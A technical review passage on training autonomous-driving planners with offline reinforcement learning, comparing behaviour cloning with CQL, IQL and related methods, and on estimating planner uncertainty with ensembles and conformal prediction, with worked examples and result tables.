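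- The data come from a noisy expert who sometimes wanders off and comes back. With enough coverage, the error bound grows with $\sqrt{H}$, compared with $H$ for cloning on the same amount of expert data. A task four times as long then doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it.

Driving only partly meets the assumptions behind these results. They assume that the total reward of any drive is capped at a constant, which suits route completion but not a reward that keeps adding points for speed. This cap is also why the cloning error grows with $H$ here rather than with the $H^2$ of Ross and Bagnell's worst case. The result on critical moments requires the log to contain every action in every state several times, but no log contains repeated left turns into the path of a close oncoming car. The theory also assumes that the state includes everything relevant, so its guarantees don't apply when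 the log leaves out the child by the van.

Kumar and colleagues tested the predictions in mazes, Atari games and robot manipulation, but not in driving. They used Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an offline method that lowers the critic's estimates for actions outside the data. Without careful tuning, CQL was often no better than cloning. In a medium-sized maze with expert data, for example, it succeeded 20.8% of the time, compared with 53.2% for cloning, and tuning raised its success rate to 55.9%. CQL's advantage was much larger when it was trained on noisy data. On a robot task of picking up and placing objects, CQL trained on noisy demonstrations succeeded in 85.7% of attempts, compared with 14.5% for cloning trained on an equal number of expert demonstrations.

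Human driving logs look more like the expert data than the noisy data, so the theory gives reason to expect a modest gain from using reinforcement learning on them, mainly in critical moments and unfamiliar situations.

### The comparison on Waymo's logs

Guillen-Perez trained three cloned planners and one CQL planner on about 200,000 Waymo scenarios, tested them in simulation on 1,000 held-out scenarios, and reported a large gain. The strongest clone and the CQL planner used the same transformer design.

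| Planner | Success | Collision | Off road | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, simple network | 5.2% | 45.8% | 32.1% | 8.9% |
| Cloning, separate encoders for cars, lanes and so on | 11.5% | 39.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% |
| Cloning, transformer | 17.3% | 31.1% | 0.7% | 18.9% |
| CQL, transformer | 54.4% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 53.2% |

CQL succeeded about three times as often as the best behavior-cloned policy and collided less than a seventh as often. Changing only the network design also helped, but far less than changing the training method.

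The cloning baseline is the weak point of the Waymo comparison. Its best version failed in more than four out of five runs, and in one example it lost control on a straight road. Its error was also noticeably higher on new data than on its training data, which is a sign of overfitting. Cloning can do far better than this, and it roughly matched plain offline reinforcement learning in the nuPlan comparison by Selim's team. Much of the gap in the Waymo comparison may therefore come from a clone that wasn't working properly.

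The CQL planner had a low collision rate, but it may have avoided some crashes by making little progress. At least 42% of its runs ended without a collision and without reaching the goal. Route points from the human's future path also made the task easier for all the planners.

This comparison comes from Guillen-Perez, an independent researcher who used Waymo's public data, although *DiDrive* credits it to Waymo. It therefore deserves less weight than a company's internal testing would. The result is decent evidence that CQL can learn stably from human logs, but weak evidence about how much it gains over good behavior cloning.

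### Toyota's experiment with imperfect drivers

Noguchi and Yamamoto came closer to the noisy-data case. Their planner receives camera images and chooses among 4,096 possible paths. They added noise to their simulated dataset by randomly shifting cloned planners' intended positions by varying amounts, and some versions of the dataset also included completely random driving.

To avoid copying the bad driving, the researchers built a "pseudo-expert" path for each situation. They found the two points on the original human drive nearest to the car, blended the human paths from those points, and picked the closest of the 4,096 options. This gives the car a human-like path back even when it has drifted off course. The policy is then trained to maximise

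$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\log \pi(a \mid s)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_E \mid s)\big].$$

$A(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average, $a_E$ is the pseudo-expert path, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to imitate that path. Setting $\alpha$ to zero led to collisions in 87.3% of safety-critical tests, while values from 0.1 to 0.4 worked best.

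They tested on 137 ordinary scenes and 20 staged hazards. All the planners below use the same basic design, called VADv2.

| Training | Collisions, ordinary | Route completed, ordinary | Collisions, hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cloning | 73.0% | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Cloning the pseudo-expert only | 66.4% | 31.8% | 38.2% |
| Offline RL, staying close to the noisy planners | 69.3% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
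| Offline RL with pseudo-expert, two noise levels | 51.1% | 52.8% | 29.9% |
| Offline RL with pseudo-expert, noisy and random data | 35.8% | 72.0% | 74.7% |

Cloning the pseudo-expert without any reward cut collisions on hazards from 65.9% to 38.2%, which was most of the safety gain. Adding reinforcement learning brought them down to 29.9% and, more importantly, raised route completion from 31.8% to 52.8%. The version that stayed close to the noisy planners had the fewest collisions on hazards but completed only 16% of its route in ordinary driving.

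The data mix mattered as much as the algorithm. With random driving in the mix, the planner did best in ordinary traffic and nearly worst on hazards. The researchers suggest that the critic rates driving straight on very highly when the alternatives in the data are mostly senseless swerves, so the planner carries on when it should stop. In a separate set of runs, the collision rate on hazards was 28.1% with a mix of mild and strong noise, 45.0% with mild noise alone and 69.4% with strong noise alone. It is odd that the mix did so much better than either type alone, and the paper gives no rule for predicting which mix will work. Under Kumar's theory, the data should cover what the best policy would do, but random driving seldom includes a well-timed stop.

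None of these planners is close to roadworthy. The main version still collided in half of the ordinary scenes.

### The case for training in a simulator

If useful data have to come from a simulator anyway, the planner could learn there by trial and error. Its training data would then include the results of its own mistakes, including the recoveries and crashes that human logs lack.

Jaeger and colleagues did this with their route-completion reward and PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that collects new drives as the policy changes. Training for 300 million simulated steps instead of 10 million raised their CARLA driving score from 31 to 64 out of 100. On nuPlan, after 500 million steps, the planner scored 91.3 among replayed cars and 90.6 among cars that reacted. The strongest purely cloned planner in their comparison scored 89.6 and 82.7, and a rule-based planner scored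 slightly higher than both, at 92.8 and 92.1. The CARLA training took a week on eight data-centre GPUs, which many research groups can afford. But the planner received perfect information about its surroundings, and the team hasn't shown that it works on a real car.

Cameras make this much more demanding, because the simulator has to produce realistic images. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started with 2,000 hours of human driving, picked 4,305 risky clips in dense traffic and built a photorealistic 3D reconstruction of each. It first trained a planner by imitation, then alternated between reinforcement learning and more imitation. With four reinforcement learning steps to each imitation step, the collision ratio on 337 held-out scenes was 0.089, compared with 0.229 for imitation alone, 0.143 for reinforcement learning alone and 0.270 for the best of the other imitation planners tested.

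However, the other road users in these reconstructions replay their recorded movements. A run also ends if the car strays too far from the human's path, because the rendered images become unreliable there. The planner can learn small corrections, but it can't learn whether an oncoming driver would yield to a left turn that the human never attempted.

Self-play supplies the missing reactions by having copies of the policy drive the other cars, so the surrounding traffic improves as the policy does. The best-known system, GigaFlow, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), which tries to adapt the approach to real roads in Tartu, Estonia. GigaFlow trained for ten days and 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026).

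That safety record comes from traffic in which the other cars were copies of the planner. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained self-play planners for up to 100 billion steps. The planners almost never caused collisions with copies of themselves, but they caused more among cars that followed a simple rule-based model, and longer training didn't close the gap. Real drivers behave differently from both the copies and the rule-based cars. *SPACeR* (2025) likewise warns that self-play policies can drift away from human behaviour and fail to coordinate with people.

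One remedy is to vary the reward. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) gives each simulated driver a collision weight drawn at random between 0 and 3, so the penalty for crashing is slight or absent for some drivers and heavy for others. This makes the traffic more varied, though not necessarily in the ways real traffic varies. Pedestrians are a further gap. In the earlier *TerraTransfer* (2026), the learned policy controls only vehicles, and the simulator places pedestrians and cyclists by its own procedure. Whether a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van therefore depends on the simulator's programming.

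Self-play may not be necessary. *DriveZero* (2026) compared it with training a single car among replayed and rule-based traffic, and found that self-play had no consistent advantage, even with twice as many training updates.

For a planner that takes in tracked objects and a map, the results from 2025 and 2026 favour simulation where a fast simulator with varied traffic exists. Offline reinforcement learning still has two advantages. Its data can include how real people responded to a real car, at least for the manoeuvres that human drivers attempted. Its experiments also require less computation, which matters most for camera-based planners. Noguchi and Yamamoto point out that online training requires rendering new drives after every change to the reward, whereas an offline team can test a new crash penalty on the data it already has.

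## Measuring how uncertain the planner is

A critic's Q-value doesn't show whether the critic trained on a thousand similar left turns or on none. To be careful in situations where the critic had little relevant training data, a planner also needs an estimate of how far off the Q-value might be.

### Two kinds of uncertainty in one left turn

Suppose the logs contain 10,000 cases in which a car waited to turn left while an oncoming car approached at 10 m/s, and the oncoming driver slowed down in half of them. A network can learn this 50% rate accurately and still be unable to predict what the next driver will do. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from events that vary even when the model is right, so another 10,000 examples wouldn't reduce it.

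Now suppose the oncoming vehicle is a tram, and the logs contain only two trams. Trams may almost never yield, but a network trained on two examples could estimate almost any probability of yielding. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and more recordings of trams would reduce it.

Hidden intentions are harder to classify. The oncoming driver may already have decided whether to yield, in which case the outcome isn't random, but the car can't observe the decision. Suppose 80% of drivers who mean to yield start braking within the next second, and 10% of the others also brake a little. If the car initially puts the chance of yielding at 50%, its estimate rises to 89% when it detects braking and falls to 18% when it doesn't. Watching for one second removes much of the uncertainty, which 10,000 more log entries would not have reduced.

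Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model's inputs. Two kinds of driver that look identical in a single frame may be easy to tell apart in 16 frames. But a model needs more data to learn from longer inputs, so adding frames turns some of the aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) discusses a similar case, a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. On one view, its uncertainty is epistemic as long as it can keep asking and becomes aleatoric when it stops. On this view, the uncertainty in the left turn becomes aleatoric when the car commits to pulling out.

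More logs of the same kind won't reduce uncertainty about the hidden intention, so for someone collecting data it behaves like aleatoric uncertainty. The car at the junction can still reduce it by waiting. None of the estimates below includes the benefit of waiting, which would require the car to keep a belief about the intention and update it as it observes more.

More data doesn't always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026) proved this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a simple construction. All the training data come from one situation, and a hidden fact determines the outcome in another. More data from the first situation never reveals that fact, but a single observation from the second does. Turning in front of a car 15 metres away is close to such a case, because sensible drivers don't do it. If it happens once in 100,000 recorded drives, engineers need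 roughly 100,000 drives before the uncertainty falls much. A few staged tests on a closed track would probably teach them more.

### Predicting more than one future

Many planners predict how other road users will move and choose a path around them. A deterministic model makes one prediction per situation. If the oncoming car is equally likely to stop or continue at 10 m/s, a deterministic model trained on squared error predicts the average, 5 m/s, even though the car never drives at that speed. Cloning averaged the human speeds past the parked van in the same way.

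Suppose the paths cross 25 metres ahead of the oncoming car, and the ego vehicle needs four seconds to clear that point. At 5 m/s the oncoming car would take five seconds to get there, so the turn looks safe with a second to spare. But half the time the oncoming car arrives in 2.5 seconds, while the ego vehicle is still in the oncoming car's lane.

Training five such models doesn't help. With enough data they all predict 5 m/s, and their agreement looks like confidence.

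The simplest remedy is a network that outputs a mean and a variance. In this case it would learn a mean of 5 m/s and a standard deviation of 5 m/s. The large standard deviation shows that the speed is uncertain, but 5 m/s is still the most likely speed under a bell curve. A mixture of two bell curves can have one peak near 0 m/s and the other near 10 m/s.

*UMBRELLA* uses a latent variable, a set of random numbers that represents whatever the observation doesn't show. During training, a second network produces these numbers using the scene that actually followed, and a penalty keeps them close to a fixed random distribution. On the road, the planner draws from that distribution, and each draw gives a different future. The planner keeps the same draw throughout an imagined drive, because Diehl and colleagues assume that people don't change their driving style from moment to moment. It consistently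 outperformed MBOP, which uses a deterministic model but is otherwise identical.

A planner can also sample many candidate paths for the ego vehicle itself and treat their spread as a sign of uncertainty. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) did this in CARLA with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path step by step. A simple rule based on the spread raised the driving score by only 1.7%.

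### Five networks value the same turn

Engineers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among an ensemble of networks. They train the networks on the same task with different random starting weights, and sometimes with different samples of the data. The networks give similar answers where the logs are dense, because they all have to fit that data, but their answers can differ where the logs are thin.

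Suppose five critics value "turn now" at 10, 10, 9, 8 and −10. The mean is 5.4 and the standard deviation is 7.7. The same critics value "wait" at 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4, with a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. By the mean alone, the car should turn. The lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the spread:

$$\text{LCB}(s,a) = \mu(s,a) - k\,\sigma(s,a),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the networks' estimates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $k$ sets the level of caution. With $k = 1$, turning scores −2.3 and waiting scores 3.4, so the car waits. Any $k$ above about 0.22 gives the same decision. Several of the rules for choosing actions pessimistically build on this bound.

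The example also shows how much a small ensemble's decision can depend on one network. If the engineers had trained only the first four networks, turning would have had a mean of 9.25 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the car would have turned. The spread is the same whether the fifth network picked up something real about close oncoming cars or its training went badly.

Agreement among critics doesn't mean an action is safe either, since all five may give it a similar average value even if it occasionally causes a crash. UNREST, a sequence model covered later, measures uncertainty from returns instead.

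When each network predicts a distribution, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Here network $i$ predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $K$ means. Suppose all five networks assign equal probability to the oncoming car stopping and continuing at 10 m/s. Each predicts a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so the aleatoric part is 25 and the epistemic part is zero. If instead three networks assign probability 1 to stopping and two assign probability 1 to continuing, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is 24. The total is almost the same, but only the second case is a reason to collect more data.

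Real networks separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty less cleanly. ICLR Blogposts reports experiments on twelve estimation methods in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they were mostly measuring the same thing. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing discussions of the two concepts are incoherent. The distinction is still useful for deciding what to do next, but a planner shouldn't rely on an exact split.

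### Checking the estimates on held-out driving

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When a model gives a 70% chance that an oncoming driver will yield, the driver should yield about 70% of the time. If the model predicts a position with a bell-shaped error distribution, about 68% of the true positions should fall within one predicted standard deviation and about 95% within two.

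To check a model's calibration, engineers set aside some drives before training, run the model on them, group its predictions by confidence and compare each group's confidence with how often its predictions were correct. They should hold out whole drives, since splitting one would put nearly identical frames in both the training and test data. They should also check left turns, parked vans and other hard scenes separately, because a model that is overconfident at junctions can look well calibrated overall if most of the test is open road.

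Q-values are harder to check than predicted positions. If no driver in the held-out logs turned in front of a close oncoming car, the logs contain no outcome to compare with the estimated value of turning. Even for actions that drivers did take, the recorded return depends on what the human did next, which may differ from what the policy would have done.

An uncertainty estimate can rank predictions correctly by error but be the wrong size, or the reverse. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the ensemble of networks in RWM-U, a learned simulator for training a four-legged robot. RWM-U deducts one standard deviation of the networks' predictions from the reward. At 100 steps ahead, the spread of the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, but only 4.6% of the errors fell within one standard deviation, when 68% should have.

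In Singh's tests, no single larger $k$ would fix this, because the spread needed multiplying by 6.6 at one step ahead and by 31 at 100 steps. A separate correction for each step restored the 68% figure, but only 84% of errors at 100 steps then fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95%. The remaining errors were larger than a bell curve predicts, and large errors matter most for collisions. Singh studied one robot and trained no policy, so the effect on a planner is unknown.

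Motorway data showed the opposite pattern. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and Dorn (2026) predicted car movements on German motorways five seconds ahead. They compared an ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation and runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. After correction, the regions meant to contain 95% of true positions contained 95.4% for the ensemble and 95.7% for dropout. But the correlation between uncertainty and error was only about 0.33 for both, so high uncertainty was a weak sign of a bad prediction.

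Their correction was conformal prediction, which works with almost any model. For example, given 99 held-out cases that the model didn't train on, the method finds the 90th smallest prediction error. If that error is 2.4 metres, it draws a circle of radius 2.4 metres around each new prediction. The circle will contain the true position at least 90% of the time, with no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. In general, for a permitted miss rate $\alpha$ and $n$ held-out cases, the radius is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest error.

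The guarantee requires the new cases to come from the same mix of driving as the held-out ones, a condition called exchangeability. The guarantee also holds only on average. If 80% of scenes are easy and the circle works in 97.5% of those, it can fail in 40% of the hard ones and still reach 90% overall.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

Ensembles fail most dangerously when their members share a mistake. If the logs include no cases of a child hidden behind a van, five networks trained on them will all predict with high confidence that driving past at full speed is safe. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of engineering simulations, makes the general point that members whose predictions are highly correlated give narrow uncertainty estimates even when the shared prediction is wrong.

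Shared architecture makes this worse. The members of Singh's robot ensemble shared 89% of their parameters. In a related experiment, training five complete networks separately nearly halved the ratio of error to spread, but the spread was still too small.

Training networks separately doesn't always make their disagreement a good measure of uncertainty. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained networks had different weights but computed nearly the same function. They kept agreeing even when the test data differed from the training data and errors grew. Young's theory shows that in some kinds of training, disagreement falls to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. In other kinds, disagreement mostly reflects how large the random starting weights were.

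Bigger models and datasets may not solve the problem. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), each ensemble member averaged several networks. As the members grew, they disagreed less, even far from the training data, and the ensemble got worse at detecting unfamiliar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports a similar decline as the training set grows. Neither paper used driving data, but driving datasets and the networks trained on them are also large.

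An uncertainty estimate can also be high everywhere. If every action has a standard deviation of 8, the lower confidence bound subtracts the same amount from each, and the ranking doesn't change. If the car instead stops whenever the standard deviation exceeds 5, it never moves. A score that is low everywhere also fails to distinguish between actions. In *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026) trained a single network to score how close an action is to the dataset. Most actions scored as familiar, so they had to rescale the scores to tell the actions apart.

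### How well the methods detect unfamiliar scenes

A common test mixes familiar and unfamiliar scenes and measures the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar scene gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) compared methods on the Shifts dataset, whose test set adds new cities, including Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, and new weather, including snow.

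| Method | AUROC on Shifts |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, one network | 52.8% |
| Behaviour cloning, ensemble of five | 52.1% |
| Deep imitative model, one network | 51.8% |
| Deep imitative model, ensemble of five | 50.9% |
| Density model of the network's internal features | 56.8% |
| Gradient score (De Vita and colleagues) | 71.0% |

The ensembles did no better than single networks, and barely better than chance. This is evidence against using them to flag unfamiliar scenes in general, but weaker evidence against using them to estimate prediction errors, since an ordinary street in a new city may be easy to predict.

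The gradient score uses the part of the scene the car has already observed. An extra network forecasts the second half of a road user's recorded movement from the first half. The score measures how much the forecast error would change the network's last layer if training continued. The size of the error alone was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 51%.

De Vita and colleagues also tested the score on a planner in a simple simulator, one second before collisions. The score reached 96.1% at intersections, compared with 64.3% for a network that reconstructs past movement. However, on another dataset, Argoverse, unfamiliar manoeuvres often produced smaller gradients than familiar ones, and the results varied more between runs. Anyone using the score would have to check whether unfamiliar manoeuvres produce larger or smaller gradients on their own data.

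*ELLIPSE* (2026) notes that ensembles and dropout need several passes through a network, which can take too long on a robot. The gradient score took 3 to 4 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond planning cycle.

Another approach is to compare each forecast with what the other road user then did. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that prediction errors often fall into a low group and a high group. Their monitor adapts its alarm threshold to the current group, which reduced false alarms and detection delays. However, the monitor can only react after the forecasts have started to go wrong, which may be too late if a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

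Conformal prediction can also set the alarm threshold. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model a camera image with the planned path drawn on it and asked whether the path was safe. They calibrated the answers using separate thresholds for safe and unsafe paths, giving more weight to earlier scenes that resembled the current one. They aimed to catch 90% of the paths that led to a collision within 2.5 seconds in the CARLA simulator.

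| Model | Unsafe paths caught before calibration | After calibration | False alarms on safe paths after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4.6% | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos | 39.1% | 88.4% | 44.5% |

Calibration came close to the target even though the test scenarios were new, but about three in four alarms with Qwen were false. That proportion would be higher in ordinary driving, where unsafe plans are much rarer. Conformal prediction can control how many dangers a monitor misses, but the monitor will still raise many false alarms if its score doesn't separate safe paths from unsafe ones well. A version that used the model's original scores caught 99.2% of unsafe paths but also flagged 95.6% of safe ones.

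The guarantee also weakens when driving conditions change, and a new planner changes them by its own behaviour. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) corrects for this. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. A planner that tolerates 10% misses can use the error that covers $90\% + \delta$ of held-out cases. If $\delta$ is 4%, it must cover 94% of them. If $\delta$ is 10% or more, no finite safety margin is large enough. *When Environments Shift* (2026) reports that a related method kept its coverage under several kinds of shift, but in a simulator, where researchers can control the change. Engineers would have to guess $\delta$ for a city with no recordings.

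## Training with conservative objectives

Ordinary Q-learning chooses whichever action has the highest estimated value. On a fixed dataset, this is often an action that no driver took and whose value the critic has badly overestimated. Conservative methods change the training objective so that such errors have less influence on the policy.

### How unlogged actions come to look best

Suppose the car ahead brakes, and every driver in the log braked in this situation. Braking has a true value of 3, and the critic has enough examples to estimate it correctly. The ego vehicle could also do ten other things, such as swerving or speeding up, each with a true value of 1. The log contains none of these actions, so the critic has to extrapolate, and its estimates for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 2.

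Each of the ten looks worth 1 on average. But Q-learning takes the maximum, and the largest of ten independent, bell-shaped errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero. The best-looking unlogged action therefore appears to be worth about

$$1 + 1.54 \times 2 \approx 4.1,$$

which beats braking. At least one of the ten looks better than braking in about 82% of such situations. With a hundred unlogged actions, the best would appear to be worth about 6.

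The Bellman equation then spreads the error backward, because the training target for the previous moment includes the inflated 4.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, 99% of the error carries over. If every step added an error of the same size, the total could approach a hundred times the original. A car learning by trial and error would swerve, receive a poor reward and correct the estimate, but offline training provides no such correction. Ordinary methods trained on fixed data can improve at first and then get much worse with further training, and a larger dataset doesn't generally prevent this.

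*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that training involves unfamiliar actions but no unfamiliar scenes, because the critic's updates use only scenes from the log. Conservative objectives mostly address these unfamiliar actions, and a planner trained with them can still drift into unfamiliar scenes on the road.

### Staying near the logged actions

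The most direct remedy is to penalise the policy for departing from what the drivers did. Zhou and colleagues give the general form:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $D$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ is from the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

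TD3+BC is the simplest version. For each log entry with observation $s$ and action $a$, it maximises

$$\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ now scales the Q-value and the second term is ordinary behaviour cloning. Suppose the driver held a steady speed, and the critic's estimate rises by 1 for each extra m/s² of acceleration. With $\lambda = 1$, the policy settles at 0.5 m/s², where the gain from accelerating harder no longer covers the penalty. If the critic wrongly puts the rise at 6, the policy accelerates at 3 m/s². The penalty limits the damage from a bad critic but doesn't remove it.

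BCQ instead trains a generative network to produce actions that drivers would plausibly take in each scene. It samples several of these actions, adjusts each slightly, and picks the one with the highest Q-value. If the generative network has learned the drivers' habits well, the critic rarely has to evaluate an action no driver would take.

How a method measures distance from the data also affects which actions its policy can choose. Suppose 10% of drivers pass the parked van at 5 m/s and 90% at 12 m/s, and the critic correctly rates 5 m/s higher. A common measure is the KL divergence, the policy's average of $\log(\pi/\pi_\beta)$. The divergence is 2.3 for a policy that always drives at 5 m/s and 0.1 for one that always drives at 12 m/s. If it is limited to 0.5, the policy can choose the slower speed only about half the time, even though the log contains plenty of examples of it.

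BEAR tries to keep the policy within the set of actions that drivers took, however rare they were. It limits the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')],$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are actions from the policy, $b$ and $b'$ come from the data, and $k$ is close to 1 for similar actions and close to 0 for very different ones. When BEAR estimates this from a handful of samples, the result depends mainly on whether the policy's actions lie near any logged ones and less on how common those are. The policy is then much freer to choose 5 m/s every time.

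### Lowering the values of unlogged actions

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the method Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves the policy alone and changes the critic. It adds a penalty to the usual Bellman error:

$$\min_Q\ \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Bellman error})^2.$$

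The first term inside the brackets is a smooth version of the maximum Q-value, and the second is the average Q-value of the logged actions. The penalty is large when some unlogged action has a higher value than the logged ones.

Take a scene with two possible actions. The log contains "brake", which the critic values at 2, and doesn't contain "swerve", which the critic values at 5. The penalty is

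$$\log(e^2 + e^5) - 2 = 5.05 - 2 = 3.05.$$

Its gradient is +0.95 for swerve and −0.95 for brake. Training moves against the gradient, so one step of size 1 would lower the value of swerving from 5 to 4.05 and raise the value of braking from 2 to 2.95.

Minimizing the Bellman error then moves the estimate for braking back towards the value implied by the logged rewards. Swerving has no log entries, so the Bellman error doesn't counteract the penalty on it, and its estimate keeps falling. Once the estimates are 0 for swerving and 3 for braking, the penalty is only 0.05 and has little further effect.

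The CQL paper also proves that a closely related penalty makes the critic underestimate the policy's value. Leaving out sampling error, each step deducts

$$\alpha\left(\sum_a \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^2}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

If drivers brake in 90% of cases and swerve in 10%, a policy that always swerves loses $9\alpha$ at that step, and one that always brakes loses $0.11\alpha$. A policy that copies the drivers' mix loses nothing. These deductions add up over later steps.

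The guarantee holds only if the weight $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh errors from limited data, though $\alpha$ can shrink as data accumulate. The bound covers the policy's average value, so the critic may still overestimate an individual logged action. The proof also assumes that drivers take every action with nonzero probability, so it covers rare swerves but not swerves that drivers never make. For those, CQL relies on the penalty working in practice.

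CQL can also push values down too far, because it lowers an unlogged action whether or not that action is bad. Zhou and colleagues make the penalty weaker for actions close to the data. In the basic version,

$$\alpha(s,a) = (1 - M(s,a))\,\alpha_0,$$

where $M$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how familiar the action is. They also let an expert compare pairs of actions during training. In their tests the expert was a stronger policy that had itself trained partly online, so the results don't show what logs alone can achieve.

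Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change the Bellman target instead. Their method uses several steps of logged rewards before relying on the critic's estimate, which keeps the values closer to those of the behaviour policy. It outperformed single-step methods on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks mostly involving simulated robots. The method is guaranteed to do at least as well as the behaviour policy, but only if the theory's assumptions hold.

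### Learning only from logged actions

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) avoids estimating unlogged actions during training. Alongside the critic, it learns a value $V(s)$ for each scene by minimising

$$\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u < 0\}\right| u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

over logged actions only. The setting $\tau$ lies between 0.5 and 1, so placing $V$ below a good action costs more than placing it above a bad one.

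Suppose half the drivers in a scene took an action worth 2 and half took one worth 6. With $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average, 4, and with $\tau = 0.9$ it is 5.6. $V$ approaches 6 as $\tau$ approaches 1 but never exceeds it, so a swerve that nobody tried can't inflate $V$. The critic then trains on the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, which contains no action from the policy.

IQL usually obtains a policy by cloning the logged actions, each weighted by $e^{\beta(Q - V)}$. With $\beta = 1$, the action worth 6 counts about 55 times as much as the one worth 2. The policy can combine good decisions from different drivers, but if every driver drove too fast in a certain kind of scene, the logs contain no better example for IQL to learn from.

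### Penalising uncertain model predictions

Some methods train a model of how traffic evolves and let the policy practise in imagined drives. The policy may then learn to exploit the model's mistakes. MOPO discourages this by reducing the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is an uncertainty estimate, often based on an ensemble. MOReL uses a threshold. If the models disagree by more than a set amount, the imagined drive ends with a large penalty, and otherwise the reward stays the same.

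Suppose a left turn earns 1 point, and the uncertainty is 0.1 when the oncoming vehicle is a car and 3 when it is a tram. With $\lambda = 1$, MOPO gives the turn a reward of 0.9 with the car and −2 with the tram. With a threshold of 1, MOReL leaves the reward for the turn unchanged with the car but ends the drive if the vehicle is a tram. The two methods differ more over a long stretch of mild uncertainty, such as twenty steps with an uncertainty of 0.5, where MOPO subtracts 10 points in total and MOReL subtracts none.

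Both methods depend on the uncertainty estimate being high where the models are wrong, so they apply little penalty where all the models make the same mistake.

### Letting a critic choose among familiar paths

Two planners from 2026 build on BCQ's idea of generating plausible actions and using a critic to select one. Both use a diffusion model as the generator.

*DiDrive*, from Guo and colleagues, gives more weight to log entries that a better policy would visit more often, and steers its generator with these weights. While driving, it generates 32 candidate actions and picks the one that a group of critics rates highest on average. The training data came from CARLA, with 80% of the driving from expert policies and 20% from random exploration. The tests below used 60 other vehicles, and each figure comes from 100 drives.

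| Method | Success, training town | Success, new town | Distance, training town | Distance, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiDrive | 85% | 81% | 254 m | 283 m |
| Diffusion-QL | 77% | 66% | 222 m | 199 m |
| CQL | 74% | 70% | 245 m | 145 m |
| TD3-BC | 72% | 35% | 238 m | 251 m |
| IQL | 33% | 58% | 237 m | 264 m |

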